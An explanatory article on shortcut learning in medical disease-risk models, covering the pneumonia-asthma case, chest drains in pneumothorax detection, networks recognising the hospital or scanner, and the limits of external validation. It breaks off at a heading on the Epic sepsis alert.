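# Spurious signals in disease-risk models and the search for robust representations of risk factors

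## What disease-risk models learn and how they go wrong

A disease-risk model estimates the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a given condition. Its input may be a chest X-ray, a set of blood tests or years of medical records, and its estimate helps a doctor decide whom to admit or examine first. The model learns from the records of past patients and can use any regularity in them, including those that come from how a hospital works rather than from the illness. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) lists such spurious correlations among the field's severe challenges. In one of its examples, a system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and details of hospital procedure, almost regardless of the X-ray.

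*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an early case from the mid-1990s. A large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic with weights set by training, but nobody could tell from the weights what a network had learned. A less accurate method in the same project produced rules in plain words. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

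The rule was true of the data, though it looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Another reason, according to Caruana's lecture slides (2017), is that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The model's low risk scores for asthmatic patients were accurate because those patients had received intensive care. If the model had guided admissions, patients with low scores would have been treated at home. Asthmatic patients would then have gone without intensive care and faced a much higher risk.

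The researchers could have fixed this fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma variable, but they worried more about faults they could not see. If the readable method had learned the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and they had probably learned others like it. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care and so look safe to send home. The team instead used logistic regression, which multiplies each of the patient's features by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but a person could see and change that weight.

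### Training, labels and scores

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on one of the project's datasets, using a typical set-up. The dataset had 14,199 patients with 46 features each, from age and heart rate to blood tests and X-ray findings. Each patient also had a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, which here was death from pneumonia. The prevalence of an outcome is the share of patients in a group who have it, and in this dataset it was 10.86%, or 1,542 deaths.

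A neural network starts training with random weights and outputs a probability of disease for each training patient. A loss function computes a penalty from the difference between that probability and the patient's label, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats. To make a prediction, the network first turns the patient's data into a list of numbers, often hundreds long, called the representation. A simple last step then computes the probability from this list. Two X-rays with nearly the same representation will therefore get nearly the same risk, whatever differences a radiologist might see between them.

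What a disease-risk model learns depends heavily on its labels. The pneumonia label recorded who died under the care patients actually received, but the doctors wanted to know who would die without admission, and the answers differ for asthmatic patients. Labels can also be inaccurate. Those in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest films, come from the text of radiology reports, and nobody verified them image by image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some films taken after treatment still carry a positive label.

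Finished models are usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pneumonia data, logistic regression reached 0.843 and the best of the newer models 0.857. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, one in ten has the disease. The average prediction of a calibrated model must therefore equal the prevalence. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) uses this fact. For the same reason, a model that is calibrated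 at one hospital will generally give wrong probabilities at another where the disease is rarer.

A flexible model can score well on its training patients by fitting coincidences, such as an odd potassium value in one man who happened to die. The standard way to catch this overfitting is to train the model on a random part of the data and test it on the rest. The pneumonia study, for example, used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. A coincidence in the training data will not recur in the test data, so the model's score drops. For this to work, no patient's data can appear in both sets. *More slices, less truth*, a study of magnetic resonance images, reports that published models usually exceed 95% accuracy when tested on randomly drawn images, but reach only 60 to 90% when tested on patients absent from the training set.

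A spurious signal is a feature that is associated with the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Testing on held-out data does not expose it when the data are split at random, because the same reasons apply to both the training and test sets. The pneumonia test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthma was associated with survival among them too. A model with the asthma rule would probably score slightly better on them than a model without it.

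In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but it did no better than chance when shape and location were no longer linked, because it had learned to use location. Using shape or counting white pixels would also have worked on the original kind of picture, since the moons were smaller, so no test on pictures from the same source could show which rule the network had learned. In the paper's scheme, an overfitted rule fails on held-out data from the same source. A shortcut, meaning a spurious signal that the trained model uses, succeeds on those data but fails on data that differ systematically, while the intended rule succeeds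 on both.

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Researchers look for its effects through external validation, in which they test the finished model on patients from a place or period that supplied no training data. This is a much harder test than a random split, but it exposes a shortcut only if the new data lack the signal that the shortcut relies on.

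### The chest drain

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays with the following contents (the numbers are invented).

| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
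| No collapsed lung | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Take a model whose only rule is that a drain means a collapsed lung. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients that it flags, is 80/100 = 0.80. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears, is 882/900 = 0.98. To get the AUROC, draw one sick and one healthy patient at random. The sick one scores higher if he has a drain and the healthy one has none, which happens with probability 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784. The two tie if both have a drain (0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016) or neither has (0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196), and half of those ties count, which adds 0.106. The total is 0.89. For any yes/no rule the same sum simplifies to

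AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

here (0.80 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.89.

By the usual standards this is a good model, and 96.2% of its answers are correct. It is also perfectly calibrated if it outputs 82% for every film with a drain (80 of 98) and 2.2% for every film without one (20 of 902). Yet it misses all 20 untreated patients, and a doctor had already diagnosed the 80 it detects and put in a drain. It gives every film without a drain the same score, so its AUROC among those films is 0.5.

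Testing on a random split would not reveal the problem, because the held-out films would contain drains in the same proportions and the AUROC would again be about 0.89. If the model were used in an emergency department that takes X-rays before any treatment, 1,000 arrivals might include 100 collapsed lungs and no drains. The model would give every film a risk of 2.2%. Its sensitivity would be 0, its specificity 1 and its AUROC 0.5.

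Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a real example of this in ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 frontal films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing network that reproduced a well-known published model, and found that films without a drain were very common among the collapsed lungs it had missed. The radiologist then sorted the collapsed-lung films in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that the cases without a drain matter more, because an untreated collapsed lung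 can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

A network that detected only drains would score about 0.5 on the untreated cases, so this one, at 0.77, had evidently learned something about the disease as well. The drain also may not explain the whole gap. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be better for films with drains.

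A later paper, *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), compared small pneumothoraces with a chest tube in the image to small ones without. It tested foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data so that their representations can be used for many tasks. Most of the models classified the small cases well when a tube was present. Without a tube, every model did no better than guessing when the researchers kept the representations fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. The models were poor at outlining the pneumothorax with or without a tube, as one would expect if their good classifications came from detecting the tube.

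Kina and Petersen built a training set in which 75% of the films with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of the other films did not. On test films that fit this pattern, either a collapsed lung with a drain or a healthy lung without one, an ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.995. On films that reversed the pattern it reached 0.226, so it usually ranked a healthy lung with a drain above a collapsed lung without one. Two foundation models with frozen representations showed a smaller gap. Both scored about 0.90 on the first group of films, and they scored 0.57 and 0.64 on the second. The test set held only 100 films and another classifier produced the drain labels, so the exact scores are unreliable, but these limitations could not plausibly explain a drop from 0.995 to 0.226.

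A model's reliance on chest drains can also appear as a difference in performance between the sexes. Earlier work had reported that models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains were not equally common in men and women, and that the difference in performance was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. Testing a model on data from a second hospital does not guarantee finding the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that the drain pattern occurs in two public collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, so a model that learned to rely on drains in one could still perform well on the other.

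### Shortcut features as causal paths

A drain and the visible edge of a collapsed lung are both associated with the disease, and nothing in the training data marks the drain as spurious. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, use causal diagrams to distinguish the two kinds of signal. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with all else held constant, would change the likelihood of B. A path is any chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two variables joined by an open path are statistically associated. A path is closed if two of its arrows point into the same variable, unless the analysis selects on that variable. Selecting on any other variable along the path also closes it.

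Bellamy and colleagues give the example of a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals. Infection clouds the lungs, so there is a path COVID-19 → lung opacity. Some hospitals take more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark on its X-rays, so there is also a path COVID-19 → admitting hospital → watermark. The number of ribs has no path to the disease. Bellamy and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one that connects to the prediction target through at least one open path that is not conserved between the training setting and the settings where the model will be used. A non-shortcut feature connects only through conserved paths. An irrelevant feature, like the rib count, has no open path to the target in the training data, so a model trained on enough data will learn to ignore it.

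The path that breaks can have several shapes. Bellamy and colleagues draw three, and drains, scanners and asthma happen to fit them.

| Shape | Training setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| The disease affects the feature | collapsed lung → treatment → drain | X-ray comes before treatment, so no drain |
| Disease and feature share a cause | disease ← hospital → scanner type | scanner type no longer goes with the kind of patient |
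| The feature affects the outcome | asthma → intensive care → survival | low score keeps the patient out of intensive care |

In the last row, asthma does make pneumonia more dangerous, so a second path runs from asthma to death, and that one is conserved. A single variable can therefore be a true risk factor and still carry a spurious signal, even one that points the wrong way. Using the model would itself break the spurious path through intensive care, because its score would determine who gets that care. This could happen even if the patients and the hospital stayed the same.

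Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. The watermark is harmless in a tool used only at the four hospitals, as long as their mix of patients stays the same. Both kinds of feature predict well in training, so telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the data, such as what a watermark is. Bellamy and colleagues propose that experts with this knowledge remove shortcut features before training, for example by cropping out the watermark. They concede that this is difficult when the signal is invisible to the eye and spread across the whole image, like the faint signature left by each manufacturer's scanner. They also concede that the definition is informal, since they set no numerical limit on how much a path can change and still count as conserved.

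### Why training favours the easy feature

The way training rewards a model partly explains why a network would rely on the drain when the lung is in the same picture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a classifier needs only some feature that separates the classes in the data at hand. A network can therefore classify these images without learning what a collapsed lung looks like.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no labels, is −ln(p) for a sick patient to whom the model gave probability p, and −ln(1 − p) for a healthy one. On the invented films, a model that outputs 10% for every film has an average loss of 0.325. A model that has learned to spot drains, and outputs 82% when it finds one and 2.2% otherwise, has an average loss of 0.143, so this one crude feature removes more than half of the loss. Over half of what remains comes from the 20 untreated patients. The model could reduce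 it by looking at the lung itself, but there are only 20 of their films to learn from. The model could also have learned from the lungs of the 80 treated patients, but their loss is now low, so they change the weights very little. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a general tendency, in which cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

They compare this to the linguists' "Principle of Least Effort", by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". In their account, what counts as little effort for a network depends jointly on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. The network that sorted stars and moons by location was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used that shortcut. Common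 optimisers also tend to find simple functions. Collecting more data from the same hospitals changes little, because the new data contains the same drains.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues have since distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Which features a model uses depends on both, so a feature that is easy to extract can displace a more reliable one. Kina and Petersen's drain experiment looks like such a case. In their training set, the presence or absence of a drain matched the label in three-quarters of cases, while the state of the lung should have matched it nearly always. The network still relied on the drain, which is a solid tube with sharp edges, whereas the rim of a collapsed lung is often a very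 thin line.

### Robust representations, risk factors and useful predictors

The alternative to a shortcut is a robust representation, whose link to disease stays the same across the hospitals and periods where the model is meant to work.

"The link" needs some care, because prevalence varies from place to place and takes the probabilities with it. *Causality matters in medical imaging* sets out the principle that helps here. If A causes B, then how often A occurs carries no information about the mechanism by which A produces B. A disease causes its signs on an X-ray. So when the disease becomes rarer, the films of sick patients should go on looking as they did, and what changes is the probability of disease given a certain film. The correction is mechanical. If a model gives risk r where the prevalence is π, the matching risk at prevalence π* is

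r* = (π*/π) r / [ (π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r) ].

If an X-ray indicates a 50% probability of disease where one patient in ten has the disease, the same X-ray indicates a probability of about 16% where one in fifty has it. A representation that needs only this adjustment for prevalence still counts as robust. When a model predicts disease from its causes, the probability of disease given those causes should be stable instead. Smoking may become rarer, but the probability of lung cancer in a smoker of given age and habits should not change as a result.

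The drain's link with disease is unstable under either reading. In the invented hospital, 80% of collapsed lungs showed a drain, while in the emergency department none did, and adjusting for prevalence cannot correct that difference. A robust representation must also predict disease, because one that assigned the same numbers to every patient would be stable only in having no link with disease anywhere.

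A disease-risk model can learn predictors that are not risk factors. A risk factor is a trait or exposure that contributes to causing the disease, while a mere predictor accompanies the disease without causing it. Lung opacity is an effect of COVID-19, but it is a useful sign on an X-ray because the infection clouds lungs in every hospital. Diagnosis relies almost entirely on such effects. Predictors are less reliable when they depend on what people and institutions do. In the pneumonia data, patients without a measured blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk of death, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. That association holds only as long as doctors keep this habit. The predicted risk also jumped slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suspect that retirement and the accompanying changes in insurance were responsible. If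 so, the jump reflects the policy of the 1990s and could move with the next reform.

A non-causal predictor remains useful when the process that links it to the outcome will persist where the model is used, and when nobody will use the prediction to change that process. An insurer who wants to forecast deaths among pneumonia patients under current care meets both conditions. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model, which assigns low risk to patients with asthma, a good one for health insurers, but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Similarly, someone counting last year's treated collapsed lungs in a hospital's own archive could reasonably search for chest drains.

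## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that finds pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays also finds it on another's. To their knowledge, nobody had done this in radiology before. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. One set was ChestX-ray14, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection with the chest drains.

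| Hospital system | Films | Patients | Films with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

They trained the same convolutional network separately on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films, and on both together. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test sets, and they used the Indiana films only for testing. The AUROCs for pneumonia were as follows.

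| Training films | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one site did worse at the other. The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled test films, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, about the same as the network trained at each site scored there. No average of 0.805 and 0.733 can reach 0.931, so the higher pooled score must come from comparing patients across the two hospitals.

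### Where the 0.931 came from

In a pooled test set, many of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of a sick patient from one hospital and a healthy patient from the other. To find the AUROC a model could reach from the hospital alone, Zech and colleagues ignored the images and scored each X-ray with its hospital's average pneumonia rate, which gave 0.861.

The published counts give nearly the same figure. The rule gives only two possible scores, so the formula from the chest-drain example applies, with "Mount Sinai" as the positive answer. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 films with pneumonia, so the sensitivity is 0.915. The NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 films without pneumonia, so the specificity is 0.799.

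AUROC = (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857

These counts cover the whole collections. In the test films, the pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai was slightly higher, about 36% judging by the published accuracies, and at that rate the rule has an AUROC of 0.86. Within either hospital, its AUROC is 0.5.

The same calculation explains the network's 0.931. In about 74% of the pairs in the pooled test set, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. Another 18% of pairs lie within Mount Sinai and 6.5% within the NIH, and these contribute 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733, or about 0.19, to the score. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked roughly 98% or more of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, compared with 73% to 81% of the pairs from a single hospital. Mount Sinai's patients may have been sicker and easier to identify, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

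A doctor at Mount Sinai only has to rank Mount Sinai's patients, so this part of the score doesn't help her. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the network caught 95% of the pneumonia films. The network correctly cleared 71% of the films without pneumonia in the pooled set, 45% in Mount Sinai's set and 23% in the NIH's.

### How well the network knew the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each film came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 films from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Some of the evidence was easy to see, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right side. But cropping out the corners would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were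 each sufficient to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

A network could even tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department, without a single error on 6,254 portable films. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images by hand and found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model built and used at a single hospital could still learn to predict pneumonia partly from the department.

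Zech and colleagues tested whether a network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia, since another network's ability to identify the hospital doesn't prove this. They drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
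|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored at the training hospitals, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. The network may also have got worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because only 39 films there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment is still much better evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates and the score changed with them.

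### COVID-19 films from two sources

Many COVID-19 detectors built in 2020 were trained on one collection of only infected patients and another of only uninfected patients, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned.

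The first dataset was built in the usual way. It combined 408 films of COVID-19 patients from an online repository, which had gathered them from scientific publications and websites, with films of uninfected patients from ChestX-ray14. The second dataset was supposed to be fairer because the same research team had published all of its films, which came from the Valencia region of Spain. But the 1,596 positive films came from several hospitals, whereas all 96,270 negative films came from a single hospital and a different period.

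The networks did very well on held-out films from their own dataset. Those trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the Valencian films. Performance also dropped sharply when networks trained on the Valencian films were tested on the first dataset, so drawing both halves of the Valencian dataset from one region had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed image features, had the same gap. The meaning of the label might also have differed between datasets, because films in publications probably show visible disease, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests and an infected person can have clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencian film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

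Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found an even larger gap in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) when they trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias, although they had cropped the films to the lungs. The network, trained on German films of COVID-19 and NIH films of pneumonia, scored 1.00 on new films from those sources and 0.38, worse than chance, on films from other sources.

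The problem lay largely in how researchers had assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared a network trained on COVIDx, an open collection merged from public sources, with one trained on films from Henry Ford Health. In the Henry Ford data, patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months. The COVIDx network scored 1.00 on its own test films and 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The Henry Ford network scored 0.78 on its own test films and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside ones. Choosing between the networks by their internal scores would have favoured the one that did worse on outside films.

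### Attribution maps and generated images

To find out what their networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first made attribution maps, which give each pixel a number for its contribution to the prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, takes a reference film from the COVID-negative training images and gradually blends it into the film under study. Along the way it measures how strongly the network's output would react to a small change in each pixel. Pixel i of film x receives the score

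φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ,

where f is the network's output, x′ the reference film and α the progress of the blend from 0 to 1. The average runs over many reference films and values of α. A pixel gets a large score if it differs from the reference films and the output is sensitive to that difference.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places outside the lungs.

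A heatmap shows where in an image a model found its evidence, but not which features it used there. This is a serious limit when the spurious signal is inside the lungs. Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks only to identify which dataset a chest X-ray came from, and on cropped X-rays the heatmaps centred on the lungs and heart (*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*). The same heatmap from a pneumonia detector would look reassuring. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about contrast and sharpness, which vary with the machine and its software. Both affect the whole image, including the diseased tissue, so no region of the heatmap would show that a model had relied on them.

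For their second technique, DeGrave and colleagues generated images with a CycleGAN, a set of networks trained together. One network converts COVID-negative films into films that look COVID-positive, and another does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish converted films from real ones, and their outputs are used to train the converters to produce more convincing images. Training also penalises the converters if a film converted there and back differs from the original, which discourages needless changes. Comparing a film before and after conversion then shows how the two groups differ.

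The converters made the lungs cloudier or clearer, so a network could learn some genuine signs of disease. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the converted films to their new class, which means the converters had altered most of what the detectors relied on.

But a converter learns how two collections differ, whether or not the detector uses those differences. It also changes the lungs, markers and borders together, so when a prediction reverses, researchers can't tell which change caused it. Generated films can also contain detectable traces of the generator. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise artificial contrast changes in normal films, then tested it on a mix of real films and synthetic ones from another generator, RoentGen. The network separated the two with an AUROC of 0.05, equivalent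 to 0.95 with the labels swapped. A detector might therefore respond to these traces instead of the feature that the researchers wanted to test.

DeGrave and colleagues edited films directly to see how the model's predictions changed. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the negative film's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying its predicted odds by about a million, and lowered the positive film's log odds by 5.63. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57. These results come from only a few films, but there is little doubt about what caused each change.

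Newer generators can make more selective edits. *RoentMod* (2025) describes one that adds a chosen disease finding to an existing X-ray. Using it, the researchers found that many public models, including foundation models, used other findings on the X-ray as shortcuts for the one they were supposed to detect. They report that training on the edited X-rays removed this shortcut.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

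Adding a second hospital's films to the training data, the obvious remedy when a model fails there, can make the model less accurate for some patients. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy with four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. For each pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital's data and another on both hospitals' data, then tested both networks at both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for the sick and the healthy at each hospital and kept the lowest of the four figures, the worst-group accuracy. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%). When they held the amount of training data constant, the share rose to 51%.

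Their explanation starts from the hospitals' different disease rates. Suppose hospital A has more pneumonia than hospital B. A network that labels every film from A as sick and every film from B as healthy will be right about the sick patients at A and the healthy patients at B, and wrong about everyone else. If training on the larger set makes a network rely on this rule, its accuracy should rise for those two groups and fall for the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. For most diseases, the harm also tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

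This is compatible with Zech and colleagues' results, where joint training left the AUROC within each hospital almost unchanged. If a network raises its scores equally for every film from one hospital, the AUROC within that hospital stays the same, but more of those films exceed a fixed cut-off, which changes the accuracy.

Compton and colleagues then discarded healthy films from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but training on the balanced pair beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of them. Discarding films also leaves less training data, and balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped.

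Part of the harm may come from a lower overall disease rate rather than from recognising the hospital. Adding a hospital with few cases lowers that rate, which makes a network less likely to call anyone sick, wherever the film comes from. Balancing raises the overall rate and also removes the link with the hospital, so its success doesn't show how much of the harm each cause explains.

### Models still recognise sites and machines

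Standard file formats and newer networks haven't made the source of a film much harder to recognise. Dack and Dai took 100,000 frontal films from each of four public collections and converted them all to the same format and size. They cropped the films to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where most markers are. Their best network still identified the collection with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of 99.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. It scored 99.0% when the films showed only heart and lung tissue, and 88.6% when they showed only the outlines of the organs.

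Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also built a near-perfect source classifier for these four collections. Compton and colleagues had already shown that such a network could work from very little of the image. Theirs identified the right one of four hospitals 73% of the time from a central square of 8 by 8 pixels.

The representations of foundation models contain the same information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier trained on such representations identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 candidates with an accuracy of 0.857, and the institution from 37 candidates with an accuracy of 0.466. If the institutions were equally common, guessing would give an accuracy of less than 0.03.

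These models may encode the hospital because that information comes with the image, not because recognising hospitals helped them. Compton and colleagues found that every network they had trained to predict disease, even on films from a single hospital, had representations that separated all four hospitals almost perfectly. A network trained on films from one hospital gains nothing from telling hospitals apart. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, a 2026 study of brain-scan foundation models, raises the same caution in its title. If the site can be read from a network before pretraining, finding it afterwards doesn't show that pretraining put it there, let alone that a diagnosis depends on it.

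*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examines how models go from recognising a machine to relying on its identity. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light, which reveals the blood and its oxygen content. The researchers found that four devices of the same commercial model differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken sensors. Two of the devices had scanned the calves of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries, and 142 healthy volunteers.

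The team corrected the images for the known faults, which considerably reduced the visible differences, but a network still identified the device with an AUROC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, imaged at several wavelengths. Detecting the artery disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

Bender and colleagues then varied how strongly the device correlated with the disease in the training data. They trained one model at a correlation of magnitude 0.5, which, with equal groups, would mean that three-quarters of the people scanned on one device were ill and only a quarter of those scanned on the other. The model did well when the test data had the same imbalance or a stronger one, but its AUROC fell sharply as the imbalance weakened or reversed. It tended to classify people scanned on one device as ill and those scanned on the other as healthy.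 Some bias was evident even at a correlation of 0.25. A model trained on balanced data performed about equally on both devices, even though its early layers still carried plenty of information about the device.

The device was recognisable in every case, but it became a shortcut only when it helped predict the diagnosis in the training data. However, the two devices used on patients were slightly different versions, and two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart. Bender and colleagues also warn that even a single machine can cause problems, because its sensors age. If a study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, the wear on the machine will correlate with the diagnosis.

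### What external validation can prove

External validation exposed most of these models, and a large drop in performance at a new hospital is a good reason not to use a model there. The drop alone doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the new hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose. In Zech and colleagues' study, most of the Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. A model could have learned real signs of severe pneumonia and still miss mild cases.

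The labels can differ too. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films used a looser standard than the other two sites, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. Some of the difference between 34.2% and about 1% therefore comes from labelling. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review labels from two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the radiologists often disagreed with the labels. In one example, the labelling software had marked pneumonia as present although the report ruled it out. A model's score may therefore fall between two such collections because the labels differ, even if the model classifies the films correctly in both.

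To tell these causes apart, an experiment has to change one of them at a time. Zech and colleagues changed the pneumonia rates, DeGrave and colleagues changed the labels and the markers, and Bender and colleagues changed the pairing of device and disease.

Good results at a new hospital also don't rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcut can work in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently, in the same way, in both of their datasets, so some of the performance that carried over may have been spurious. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Either of these, like chest drains, can correlate with the diagnosis in many places.

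Zech and colleagues' network trained on NIH films scored 0.725 in Indiana, not significantly below its 0.750 at NIH, although with 39 cases the test could have missed a sizeable drop. At Mount Sinai the same network scored 0.695, significantly lower than at NIH. Researchers who had validated it only in Indiana would have had no warning of that drop.

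## The Epic sepsis alert and the doctors' own suspicions

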